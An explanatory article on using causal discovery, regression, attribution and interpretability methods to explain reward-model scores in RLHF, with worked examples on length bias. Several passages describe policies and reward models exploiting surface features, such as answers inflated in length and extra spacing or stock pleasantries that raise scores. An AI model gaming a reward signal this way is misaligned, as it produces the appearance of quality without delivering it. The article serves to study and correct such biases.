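# Explaining Reward Model Scores with Causal Discovery

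## Reward models, response features and causal graphs

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, a single number that approximates a human judgment of how good the response is. Developers use reward models mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training in which a language model writes responses and an algorithm adjusts the model so that later responses score higher. The score does not show which properties of the response produced it. One way to investigate this is causal discovery, a family of statistical methods that infer cause-and-effect diagrams from data. Another is to edit responses and score them again.

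### How a reward model learns to score

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model that can already follow instructions. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design. The body of the language model turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, and a small added part called the reward head, typically a single linear layer, turns that list into the score.

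The training data consist of pairs. A person, or sometimes another model, looks at two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Nobody supplies a score. The link between the marks and the scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, with $y_w$ for the response that won and $y_l$ for the one that lost. The model sets the probability of the observed choice at

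$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then minimises the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

averaged over all the pairs.

Suppose the network gives the winner 2.0 and the loser 0.5. The difference is 1.5, the predicted probability of the actual choice is about 0.82, and the loss is about 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be about 0.18 and the loss about 1.70, and training would push about four and a half times as hard to raise the winner's score relative to the loser's.

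The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both leaves the result unchanged, so the training data cannot determine the zero point of the scale for a given prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) state in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that preference data can identify differences in reward between two responses to the same prompt, but not the absolute values. A response that scores 4 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a response that scores 2 on another, which complicates pooling scores across prompts.

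The label on a pair records which response the annotator chose, but not why. Suppose the annotator chose a response because it was correct, but it was also longer and more polite than the other. A network can lower its loss on that pair by raising the score for correctness, length or politeness. If the three usually occur together in the data, many different scoring functions will fit the labels about equally well. The trained model still outputs only a single number for each response. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *RewardExplainer* that comparing two scores shows which response the model ranks higher, but not which features or behaviours drove the difference.

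### Why the reasons matter

If people only read the scores, this would be a modest inconvenience. But RLHF optimises against them. The language model in training, which the field calls the policy, normally earns the score minus a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. The best possible policy under that arrangement has a known form, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, take as their starting point:

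$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 0.5$, if one response scores one point higher than another, training multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by $e^2$, or about 7.4. The effect is the same whether the extra point was for being correct or for being long.

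Length is the best-documented case. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a policy on WebGPT, a set of long-form questions with human preference labels. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). When they compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the improvement in reward score remained. They then replaced the reward model with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. Simulated judges preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the real reward model.

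Those were 2023 reward models, and developers have since worked to remove the preference for long answers. Lamparth and colleagues, using a recent reward model, found that training with no length penalty increased reply length only from 192 to 204 tokens. But length bias persists, and in some newer models it has reversed. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models a choice between an incorrect answer to a school maths question and a correct one, which was either concise or padded to nearly three times the length. An older model picked the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several newer ones picked it less often, so a short wrong answer could beat a long correct one. Yet one of the newer models, Skywork-Llama-8B, whose bias the researchers class as an overcorrection against length, still gives higher scores to longer responses on RewardBench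 2, a general test set for reward models (a rank correlation of 0.267). The two results come from different data and do not contradict each other, but the correlation alone would have been misleading about how padding affects the model's scores for maths answers.

A wrong guess does harm because developers act on it. When Lamparth and colleagues subtracted a length penalty from the score, the replies got shorter, but the policy also began to express more confidence and answered open-ended factual questions less accurately. Neither of these two changes happened without the penalty.

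### Features as functions of the text

Studying which properties of a response affect its score requires expressing those properties as numbers. A feature is a function that takes a prompt and a finished response and returns a value. Some features are counts. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters to measure length, and also counts exclamation marks and the double asterisks that produce bold text. Other features require judgment. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) use yes-or-no features such as whether a response is helpful. They keep the prompt as an input because the answer can depend on it. For example, a recipe helps someone who asked about cooking but not someone who asked about history.

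Any list of features leaves out most of the text. Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018), in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, call the function that reduces text to features a codebook, after the manuals that human coders use to sort documents. They argue that no single codebook is correct. Which one is useful depends on the question. Two responses can match on every listed feature and still receive different scores, because the reward model works from the full text.

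### Causal graphs

A causal graph is a diagram with one node for each variable and arrows between them. An arrow from length to score means that changing a response's length, while holding the other variables in the graph fixed, would change its score. The arrows depend on which variables the graph includes. For example, adding a node for "number of worked examples" may replace a direct arrow between two variables with a path through the new node. The graphs here contain no loops, so no variable causes itself, even indirectly.

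The idea of changing a variable has its own notation, the do-operator. The expression $p(\text{score} \mid \text{length} = \text{long})$ describes the scores one finds by picking the long responses out of a pile. The expression $p(\text{score} \mid \text{do}(\text{length} = \text{long}))$ describes the scores one would find after taking every response in the pile and making it long. The average effect of length is the mean score after making everything long, minus the mean score after making everything short. (With text, "making it long" needs further specification, since the added words have to say something.)

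The two expressions differ when there is **confounding**, an association that arises because something else, such as the prompt, influences both variables. Suppose a reward model scores 100 answers to quick factual questions and 100 answers to requests for an explanation. It gives every answer in the first group a 1 and every answer in the second a 3, whatever its length. Writers gave long answers to 20 of the factual questions and 80 of the requests for an explanation. Long answers then average 1.2 points more than short ones (2.6 versus 1.4), even though lengthening an answer would not change its score.

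When the confounder is in the data, there is a remedy, which Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*, set out under its usual name of back-door adjustment. Compare long and short answers within each kind of prompt, then average the differences over the kinds:

$$\mathbb{E}_C\big[\,\mathbb{E}[S \mid \text{long}, C] - \mathbb{E}[S \mid \text{short}, C]\,\big].$$

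If $S$ is the score and $C$ is the kind of prompt, both differences in the example are zero, and so is the estimated effect. This remedy depends on knowing what to put in $C$. Reber and colleagues give an example in which the most negative responses in a dataset also happen to have more typos and sloppier formatting, which an analyst might not know to include. Comparing average scores for positive and negative responses then measures the combined effect of sentiment, typos and formatting, and can show a large "effect of sentiment" in a reward model that is insensitive to sentiment.

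Such structures produce **conditional independence** in data. If a reward model responds only to word count, and each worked example adds words, the number of examples and the score will rise together. But among responses of exactly 300 words, knowing the number of examples doesn't help predict the score. The two variables are independent conditional on length, and the graph has no direct arrow between them, only a path from examples through length to score. Confounding can also produce conditional independence. In the example with the two kinds of prompt, length and score are associated across all 200 answers but independent within each kind.

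A **collider** is a variable with two arrows pointing into it, such as a score that length and politeness both raise. In a simple example, writers choose the two independently, half of all responses are long, half are polite, and each property adds one point. Keeping only responses that score at least 1 removes those that are neither long nor polite. Every remaining short response is polite, while only half of the long ones are. Selecting on the score has created an association between two features that are unrelated across all responses. An analyst who studies only top-scoring responses, which are easy to obtain, makes this selection. Conditioning on a collider makes its parents associated, whereas conditioning on the middle of a chain or fork makes the ends independent, so data without any experiment can sometimes reveal which way arrows point.

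### What "unmeasured" means for a fixed function

Most of these methods were developed to study people and institutions, where outcomes can depend on unrecorded factors. Pryzant and colleagues study how the politeness of a complaint affects a company's response time, which might also depend on a clerk's workload. Human preference labels can depend on unrecorded factors too. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe medical experts who ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and also like jargon more than other users do, so the user's expertise confounds the relation between the answer and the label.

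Once a reward model has been trained and its weights are fixed, by contrast, its score depends only on the prompt and the response, so the same text gets the same score. A past annotator's expertise may have shaped the weights, but it cannot change the score of a particular response today. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022) treats it as an often reasonable assumption that a text carries information about all the common causes of one of its properties and the outcome. When the outcome is a reward model's score, the text contains everything that affects it by construction.

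Hidden confounding is possible even when the whole text is available, because the analyst cannot adjust for all of it. Adjustment compares responses that differ in the feature of interest, such as length, but agree on everything adjusted for, and two responses with identical text cannot differ in length. The analyst therefore adjusts for a shorter list of features, and anything omitted from the list can confound the result. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) shows that approximating the rest of the text poorly biases the estimated effect of the feature under study.

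An "unmeasured common cause" of a feature and the score is therefore a property of the text, or of how it was written, that is missing from the feature list. Suppose a dataset mixes answers from a strong and a weak language model, and the strong model's answers are longer and more often correct. If the list includes length but omits correctness, length will be associated with the score even when the reward model responds only to correctness. The strength of the model that wrote the answer is a hidden common cause here, though it affects the score only through the text.

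*Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020) assumes that some set of high-level features approximately determines an image classifier's output and that the analyst observes only part of that set. The paper acknowledges that its causal graph is deliberately coarse, since the network computes its output from pixels. Similarly, a reward model computes its score from tokens, and a feature such as response length need not correspond to any component inside the model.

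### Two kinds of arrow

In a graph over features and a score, the arrows into the score describe the reward model. They show how the score would change if the text were different. The arrows between features describe the writer, meaning the person or language model that produced the responses. For example, an arrow from supporting detail to length means that this writer uses more words when adding a fact. That arrow doesn't depend on the reward model, and a different writer could have different arrows between the same features.

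The division follows Pryzant and colleagues, who separate the properties a writer puts into a text from the properties a reader perceives before reacting. In their diagram, the writer's choices are correlated with one another and reach the reader through the text, and the reader's perceptions produce the outcome. The same scheme applies when the reader is a reward model.

An arrow from the score to a response feature can be ruled out in advance. Sani and colleagues forbid any path from the output back to the features, because the content of an image may affect the classifier's output but the output cannot affect the image. Similarly, a response's score cannot change its length, since the response was complete before the reward model processed it. If the writer is a policy that has already trained against the same reward model, earlier scores have shaped its habits, and it may combine length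 with politeness because both raised its scores during training. That history is a common cause of the features and gives no reason to draw an arrow from the present score to them.

Much of the work on reward models uses "causal" for a different relation. Yang and colleagues call response length "non-causal" because it does not drive the true reward. Their own diagram still has an arrow from the non-causal factors to the score that a standard reward model predicts, an influence they aim to correct. In explaining the score, length counts as a cause whenever changing it would change the score, even if that influence is unwanted.

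## What a causal explanation claims that an associational one does not

An association between length and score does not show what lengthening a response would do to its score. Two reward models can produce exactly the same association even if lengthening a response affects their scores differently, as the following example shows.

### Two reward models with the same correlation

The example has four variables. $P$ is a length instruction that the writer receives, such as "keep it short" or "write at length". The reward model never receives it. $D$ is the amount of supporting detail in the response, $L$ is its length and $S$ is its score. $P$ and $D$ vary independently, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The writer's habits determine length:

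$$L = 0.6P + 0.6D + \text{noise}, \quad \text{noise variance } 0.28.$$

Responses get longer when the instruction asks for length and when there is more detail to fit in. The variance of $L$ is 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.28 = 1, so one unit of length is one standard deviation. Two different reward models then score the responses:

- Case A: $S = D + \text{noise}$, with noise variance 1. The reward model responds to detail and ignores length.
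- Case B: $S = 0.6L + \text{noise}$, with noise variance 1.64. The reward model responds to length and ignores detail.

The noise in $S$ stands for other properties of the text that affect the score and have no connection with $P$, $D$ or $L$.

In both cases the score has variance 2 and its covariance with length is 0.6. The correlation is therefore $0.6/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.42, and a regression of score on length has a slope of 0.6. If all the variables are normally distributed, length and score have the same joint distribution in both cases, so no amount of data on those two variables can distinguish the cases.

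Suppose someone pads a response by one unit of length and changes nothing else. The score stays the same in case A and rises by 0.6 in case B.

| | Case A: score responds to detail | Case B: score responds to length |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of length and score | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Slope of score on length | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Effect of one extra unit of length alone | 0 | 0.6 |
| Coefficient on length, controlling for detail | 0 | 0.6 |
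| Coefficient on length, controlling for the instruction | 0.94 | 0.6 |

A developer who sees only the slope might subtract $0.6L$ from every score, which makes the corrected score uncorrelated with length in both cases. The subtraction removes the influence of length in case B but creates one in case A, where padding used to have no effect and now lowers the score by 0.6 points per unit. Also in case A, one unit of detail adds 0.6 units of length, so it now raises the score by 0.64 points instead of 1.

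### What regression coefficients measure

A regression coefficient on length gives the expected difference in score between two responses that differ by one unit of length and have the same values for the other variables in the regression (the controls). Whether it also gives the effect of lengthening a response depends on which controls the regression includes.

Detail is the right control in case A. If two responses contain equal detail and one is longer, the extra length came from the instruction or from noise, and neither affects the score. The coefficient on length is therefore correctly 0.

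Controlling for the instruction makes the estimate worse, even though the instruction is a known cause of length. Among responses written under the same instruction, the variance of length falls from 1 to 0.64, because the instruction no longer contributes to it. The covariance between length and score stays at 0.6, because all of it came from detail. The coefficient on length therefore rises from 0.6 to 0.6/0.64, or 0.94, although the true effect is zero. The instruction gets a coefficient of −0.56. If two responses are equally long but only one writer was told to write at length, that writer's response probably contains less detail, so it scores lower on average. An analyst could easily read the −0.56 as evidence that the instruction lowers scores, when it has no effect on them.

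The regression's fit does not reveal the mistake. Length alone explains 18% of the variance in scores, while length and the instruction together explain 28%. The larger regression therefore predicts scores better, even though its estimate of the effect of lengthening is less accurate.

The instruction can still help if the analyst uses it to compare changes in score with changes in length. A one-unit change in $P$ lengthens responses by 0.6 in both cases, but it changes the average score by 0 in case A and by 0.36 in case B. Dividing the change in score by the change in length gives the correct effect of length in each case, 0 in A and 0.6 in B. $P$ is an instrumental variable, meaning that it affects length, is independent of detail, and can affect the score only through length. The same difference in how $P$ relates to $S$ lets FCI, a causal discovery algorithm that allows for unmeasured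 common causes, distinguish the two cases even when $D$ is not recorded.

With real preference data, the analyst does not know the equations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) studfies 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions, regressing the choice between two answers on the differences in their citations, length and content. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win with human judges, and 12.8 points less likely to win with Skywork-Critic-70B, a language model trained to judge responses. Both answers in a pair addressed the same question and drew on the same retrieved documents, so neither the question nor the documents can be a confounder, but others remain possible. For example, answers with many citations may summarise their sources less well. The researchers therefore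 describe their coefficients as correlations and make no causal claim.

They also ran an experiment on a second, smaller dataset, in which they edited the reference list of one answer and left its text alone. When they replaced publication years with wrong ones or shuffled the words in titles, the preference of four language-model judges for the edited answer fell by between 5.9 and 20.1 points. The edits caused this drop, since nothing else differed between the versions. But they didn't change the number of references, so they do not test the coefficient on citation count. The result is also compatible with the regression on the larger dataset, where none of the four judges had a significant preference for newer or older sources, because a judge can react to a wrong date without preferring sources of a particular age.

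### Total and direct effects

Even a well-run experiment needs a more exact question than "what is the effect of detail?" when adding detail also makes the response longer. The **total effect** of one extra unit of detail lets length respond as it normally would:

$$\mathbb{E}[S \mid \text{do}(D = d+1)] - \mathbb{E}[S \mid \text{do}(D = d)].$$

The **controlled direct effect** holds length at a chosen value $l$ while detail changes:

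$$\mathbb{E}[S \mid \text{do}(D = d+1, L = l)] - \mathbb{E}[S \mid \text{do}(D = d, L = l)].$$

In case A, the total effect and the controlled direct effect of detail on the score are both 1. In case B, the total effect is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, because detail adds length and length raises the score, but the controlled direct effect is 0. So in case B, it is true both that detail raises the score and that the reward model does not respond to detail itself.

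The total effect depends partly on the writer. If a terser writer added only 0.2 units of length per unit of detail, the total effect in case B would drop to 0.12 with the same reward model. Someone auditing the reward model therefore wants the direct effect, while someone predicting whether a policy will gain from adding detail wants the total effect, measured on that policy's own outputs.

*Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2022) builds an explanation method around total effects. Its main example is a policy that decides how much to irrigate a crop, where humidity affects the decision both directly and through the crop's weight. The method takes the causal graph as given and fits a function with an added noise term for each variable. To explain a particular decision, it works out the noise values that must have occurred, shifts humidity slightly,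 recalculates everything downstream, and divides the change in irrigation by the size of the shift.

The researchers' claim that associational methods capture only direct effects is true of methods that change one input to a policy and hold the others fixed, but not of association in general. In case B, regressing the score on detail alone gives 0.36, which is the total effect. In case A, regressing the score on length alone gives 0.6, even though the total and direct effects of length are both zero.

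### LIME and SHAP

The most widely used explanation tools instead divide a single prediction among the input features. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many altered copies of an input, usually by deleting words if the input is text. It runs the model on these copies and fits a simple linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The coefficients of that linear model are the explanation.

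Scoring a response with words missing is an intervention on the reward model's input. It shows how the score changes when particular words are removed, which often leaves fragments that no writer would produce. It cannot separate the effect of length from that of detail, because deleting an informative word reduces both.

To attribute a score to length and detail themselves, an analyst must first fit a surrogate, a model that predicts the score from the feature values. The explanation describes the surrogate. With both features available, the best surrogate is $f = D$ in case A and $f = 0.6L$ in case B. If the analyst never measured detail, the best surrogate is $0.6L$ in both cases, and any attribution method will assign the whole score to length.

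SHAP divides the prediction using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. It starts from the average prediction, brings in the features one at a time, and records how much the prediction changes when each arrives. A feature's share is its average change over all possible orders. The calculation needs a rule for the features that have not yet arrived, and there are three main candidates:

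- Marginal: draw the absent features from their overall distribution, ignoring the features already present.
- Conditional: draw them from the responses that share the values already present.
- Causal: set the present features to their values, as the do-operator does, and let the absent ones respond according to a causal graph.

For a response one unit above average in both length and detail, the three rules give these shares:

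| Rule | Case A: length | Case A: detail | Case B: length | Case B: detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Causal | 0 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.18 |

The conditional rule gives length a share of 0.3 in case A, although length does not appear in the surrogate. When length is added first, the expected prediction rises by 0.6, because responses one unit longer than average have 0.6 units more detail than average. When length is added second, detail is already known, so length adds nothing. The share of 0.3 is the average of 0.6 and 0.

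Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, object to the conditional rule for this reason. They argue that dropping a feature should count as an intervention on the function's inputs, and that the marginal rule matches this. Their argument contradicts the theoretical justification for the SHAP software, which starts from the conditional rule. But the software approximates conditional averages with marginal ones, so parts of it are still correct by their account. They think it is a mistake to try to "improve" SHAP with better conditional estimates.

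*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) agrees that features should be set, not merely observed, but also counts how the change affects other features. Under its definition, a feature receives zero if it contributes to the prediction neither directly nor indirectly. In case B, detail affects the score only by lengthening the response, and it gets 0.18 because this indirect contribution counts. The marginal and causal rules disagree because the marginal rule describes the surrogate alone, while the causal rule describes the surrogate together with the writer.

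The causal rule also requires the analyst to supply the graph. In case A, an analyst who wrongly drew the arrow from length to detail would conclude that lengthening a response adds detail, and length would get 0.3 again. For reward models, the graph is usually uncertain, so causal Shapley values cannot replace causal discovery, though they can use its result.

The choice of rule matters less when features are unrelated. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) notes that the marginal and conditional rules agree only if the features are mutually independent, and here length and detail have a correlation of 0.6. The survey also cites Krishna and colleagues, who compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction. Some disagreement is unavoidable. Bilodeau and colleagues have proved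 impossibility theorems for feature attribution, which the survey summarises as showing that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

One common requirement is completeness, which means that the shares must add up to the prediction minus a baseline. Suppose length is the only feature, and lengths 0, 1 and 2 are equally common. One reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2, and another scores them −2, 3 and 2. If the baseline is the average score, it is 1 for both models, so completeness gives length a share of 2 − 1 = 1 in both for a response of length 2. Yet shortening that response to length 1 lowers its score by a point under the first model and raises it by a point under the second. The share correctly compares the response's score with the average, but even without confounding, it doesn't show how an edit would change the score.

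### Direct effects inside the network

The same distinctions apply to the parts of a reward model. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* uses a controlled direct effect to remove stylistic biases without retraining. It treats the text $x$ as the cause, the score $r$ as the outcome, and the activations $m$ of certain neurons as a mediator, a variable through which part of the effect passes. The ordinary difference in score between two responses is then a total effect:

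$$r(x_1, m(x_1)) - r(x_2, m(x_2)).$$

The method replaces the activations of those neurons with fixed values $m^*$, the medians over 500 validation examples, and compares the responses again:

$$r(x_1, m^*) - r(x_2, m^*).$$

If the neurons carried information only about length, this would be the difference in score without the influence of length through those neurons. But the researchers choose the neurons by association. For each of five features, including length and bold text, they take the neurons whose activations have the highest and lowest rank correlations with it. In the example, a neuron that encoded detail perfectly would have a correlation of 0.6 with length. In case A, where the reward model responds only to detail, fixing that neuron's value would remove the influence of detail and leave the length bias at zero.

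The results are mixed. The method altered 1.7% of the neurons in GRM, a reward model with 2 billion parameters, and 0.085% in FsfairX, a larger one. After the change, GRM preferred the longer of two responses less often when labelling new training data, but FsfairX did not. On pairs in the RewardBench test set where the shorter response was better, accuracy barely rose, from 89.34% to 89.42% for GRM and from 77.93% to 78.02% for FsfairX. A plain length penalty raised FsfairX's accuracy on those pairs to 85.12%, but reduced its accuracy on pairs where the longer response was better from 95.14% to 93.45%. Language models trained on labels from the altered reward models did better on several tests. This is evidence that the intervention is useful, but it does not establish that the chosen neurons carry the biases the researchers named them after.

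Nadaf (2026) compared an observational measure with an intervention in *reward-lens*, a software library for examining the inside of reward models. A transformer with 32 layers has 64 main blocks, an attention block and an MLP block in each layer. Each block adds a list of numbers to a running total, which the linear reward head turns into the score, so the score splits exactly into one contribution per block. The observational measure, linear attribution, calculates these contributions without an experiment. The intervention, activation patching, replaces a block's output for one response with the same block's output for another, then reruns the rest of the network to see how far the score moves.

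Blocks with larger contributions did not tend to have larger effects when patched. The mean rank correlation between contribution and effect was −0.256 for the reward model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and −0.027 for ArmoRM. On one pair of responses about helpfulness, the last three MLP blocks of the Skywork model had the largest contributions, with 5.60 points for the final one, but almost no effect when patched. The first MLP block had the largest effect, 30.31 points.

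Part of this follows from the definitions. A block's contribution counts only what it passes directly to the reward head, whereas patching the block also changes the input to every later block. Attribution is therefore closer to a direct effect and patching to a total effect, so an early block can have a small direct contribution and a very large total effect. Nadaf adds that the network is redundant, so other paths can compensate when a late block changes. Redundancy cannot fully explain the result for the final MLP block, because no later block can compensate for it. The methods' different points of comparison might also contribute. A block that adds about 5 points to both responses makes a large contribution to each, but swapping its output between them changes their scores little.

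The sample was also very small. Other parts of the study use about 695 pairs of responses per model, but this comparison uses one pair for each of three categories, so each mean summarises three correlations. These correlations range from −0.445 to −0.067 for the Skywork model and from −0.282 to +0.125 for ArmoRM. They are enough to show that a large contribution does not guarantee a large effect, but not to estimate how often the two diverge.

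Elsewhere in the same study, a linear measure did predict the effect of an intervention. Nadaf extracted directions in the Skywork model's activations for six concepts, including verbosity and confidence, and measured how closely each aligned with the reward head. For all six, adding the direction to the activations raised the score by about 2.9 times its alignment. But changing the activations can affect the score differently from editing the text. Adding the verbosity direction raised the score, while the same model scored the longer version lower on average in three test pairs. The confidence and hedging directions both raised the score, though one would expect them to have opposite effects. The directions may not represent the concepts they are labeled with.

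### When a regression predicts an experiment

Observational estimates can also perform well. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, asked language models which of two numbers, baby names or fictional cities they preferred. They ran 20,000 comparisons for each model and kind of item, covering 200 pairs in both orders under 50 wordings of the question. They fitted a regression in which each feature of an item, such as being prime or starting with a vowel, multiplies the item's odds of being preferred.

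The regression was tested on minimal pairs, in which one feature differs and the other listed features stay as constant as possible. Although it had been fitted only to the original comparisons, its predictions correlated with the win rates in the minimal pairs at 0.941 for numbers and 0.884 for names. The average error was 5.1 percentage points for numbers and 7.8 for names, which is small compared with the strongest preferences but could hide or reverse a weak one.

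Raw win rates would have been a poor guide to whether the models preferred round numbers. In the original comparisons, multiples of ten won between 37% and 52% of the time against other numbers, depending on the model, which suggests indifference or mild dislike. In the minimal pairs, they won 81% to 85% of the time. The models also tended to favour primes and larger digit sums, which could have masked a preference for round numbers, because a multiple of ten is never prime and its final zero adds nothing to its digit sum.

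This case also shows that everything else can't always be held fixed. The other features on the list include being even and being a multiple of five, and a number with both properties is a multiple of ten. No pair can therefore differ on being a multiple of ten and agree on the other two. The 81% to 85% comes from pairs in which another listed feature also changed, and it can't estimate a pure direct effect of being a multiple of ten because there isn't one. The raw win rate instead measures how round numbers do with all their usual properties.

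The success of this regression is compatible with the failure of linear attribution in reward-lens, because Blumer and colleagues varied properties of the input, while Nadaf varied components of the network. Components feed into one another, so changing one changes what later ones compute. The regression also pooled many items in which the features occurred in different combinations, which let it adjust for one feature while estimating another. Linear attribution gives an exact breakdown of the calculation for a given response and makes no such adjustment.

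The conditions also favoured the regression. A number below 1,000 has few properties, and the feature list covered many of them. The researchers drew and paired the numbers at random, so no writer had shaped them in response to an instruction. Names have more associations that a list could miss, which may be why the prediction was less accurate for them. And because the minimal pairs held constant the same features that the regression controlled for, a property missing from the list could have biased both results in the same way.

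Responses scored by a reward model meet few of these conditions. They can run to hundreds of words and are written to suit a prompt. When Reber and colleagues test actual reward models, they find gaps between naive comparisons and estimates from rewritten responses.

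## Choosing and measuring the features

An analysis of real reward model scores starts with a table. Each row is a response, one column holds the score, and the other columns hold the features. The analyst has to decide which features to include and how to measure them. A poor choice can add a false arrow to the causal graph or remove a true one, even if the analyst does everything afterwards carefully.

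### A list written in advance

The simplest source of features is a list that a person designs before looking at any scores. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses seven features, motivated by earlier evidence that reward models and language-model judges react to length, formatting, confidence, agreement with the user and similar surface properties. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* uses five and acknowledges that its method may not extend to biases outside those five.

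Features on such a list have clear definitions, and because the analyst fixes them in advance, chance patterns in the scores cannot influence the choice. But both lists were built to remove biases, so they contain only unwanted influences. A causal graph also needs desired influences, such as correctness, because omitting them can confound the effect of length.

### Candidates from a language model

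A person listing features by hand will miss any they don't think of. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had a language model propose the features instead. They sampled responses to prompts on a given topic from several open models, scored them, and showed the responses and scores to the language model, which suggested properties more common in the high-scoring responses. They tested each suggestion by having another model rewrite responses with and without the property. A language model then wrote variations on the most promising suggestions, and they repeated the cycle.

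The search covered 20 topics and one reward model, Skywork-V2-8B. It looked for properties that the reward model favoured and a language-model judge disliked. Seventeen candidates from seven topics reached the final test on new prompts, and ten passed for both the reward model and the judge. One candidate was putting three spaces between words in answers about political opinions, which a person listing features by hand would probably not have included. The search found it after one sampled response contained a typo, which led to a suggestion about spelling errors, then repeated words, then extra spacing. The reward model penalised spelling errors and repeated words but rewarded extra spacing.

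Wang and colleagues added artificial biases to a reward model to see what the search might miss, then checked whether the language model suggested the right property. It often did even when the bias was weak compared with the noise in the scores. The frequency of the property mattered more than the strength of the bias, and detection worked best when many responses had the property and many lacked it. However, each estimate rests on only ten runs.

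He and colleagues also start from a language model's suggestions and test them with rewrites, but they train the model to make better suggestions. Either method can supply candidate features for a causal graph. However, Wang and colleagues' search has the same gap as the lists above, since it discards any feature the judge also likes, including correctness. Because the suggestions come from looking at scores, the analyst should build the graph from different responses. Otherwise, a feature that matched high scores by luck will match them again.

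### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that looks for recurring patterns in the lists of numbers that another network computes from text. Its encoder turns such a list $x$ into a second list $z$, in which only a few entries differ from zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild $x$ from those few entries. In one common version,

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b,$$

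where TopK keeps the $K$ largest entries and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts the weights to make $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible. With so few entries available for any one text, each entry tends to specialise in a pattern that many texts share. These entries are the features. They have no names at first, so a language model reads texts in which a feature is strongly active and writes a description.

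An early attempt to apply autoencoders to a reward model was made in 2024. The reward model had about 7 billion parameters, and the autoencoders produced about 32,000 features for each of six layers. Features for web addresses, repeated text and the phrase "I don't know" were among the influential ones, and all of these lowered the score. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer raised the score. Switching off the matching features usually closed only part of the gap in score, so the named features were an incomplete explanation. The reward model was also weak and trained on inconsistent data, and newer models may not behave the same way.

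Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built the autoencoder into the reward model. Their model, SARM, keeps the first half of a language model's layers, passes the activations at the final token through a pretrained encoder, and computes the score as a weighted sum of the features:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i z_i.$$

The encoder has 16 times as many features as the language model has activations at that point. The version based on Llama-3 8B has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any response. It scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, and the best of the other reward models in the comparison scored 72.5. It scored 68.4 with a randomly initialised encoder instead of the pretrained one.

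The weights show exactly how much each feature adds to the score, but the descriptions of the features are less certain. A feature described as "ethical considerations" has a positive weight, and one of the example texts that activate it is a stock closing line inviting further questions. Zhang and colleagues changed the weight of a feature related to safety, which raised the scores of safe responses and left most other scores unchanged. This confirms that the feature is active mainly on safe responses. The experiment does not show which edit to a response would activate the feature, because it changed the reward model, not the text.

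SARM's features would also cause a problem in a graph that includes length. They are computed from the text, and together they determine the score exactly. If an analyst controlled for all of them, length would show no remaining effect, even if lengthening a response reliably activated features with positive weights.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, applied autoencoders to the human choices that reward models learn from. They converted both responses in a pair to embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise a text), subtracted one from the other, and trained an autoencoder on the differences. They used 32 features for each of seven datasets, with about four active per pair. They then estimated how each feature related to the annotators' choices, controlling for the difference in length between the two responses.

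On LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered a response's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points, and Markdown formatting raised it by 19. Movva and colleagues swapped the labels on up to 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, then retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), and its other abilities did not suffer. The refusal preference in the data therefore affected what the reward model learned.

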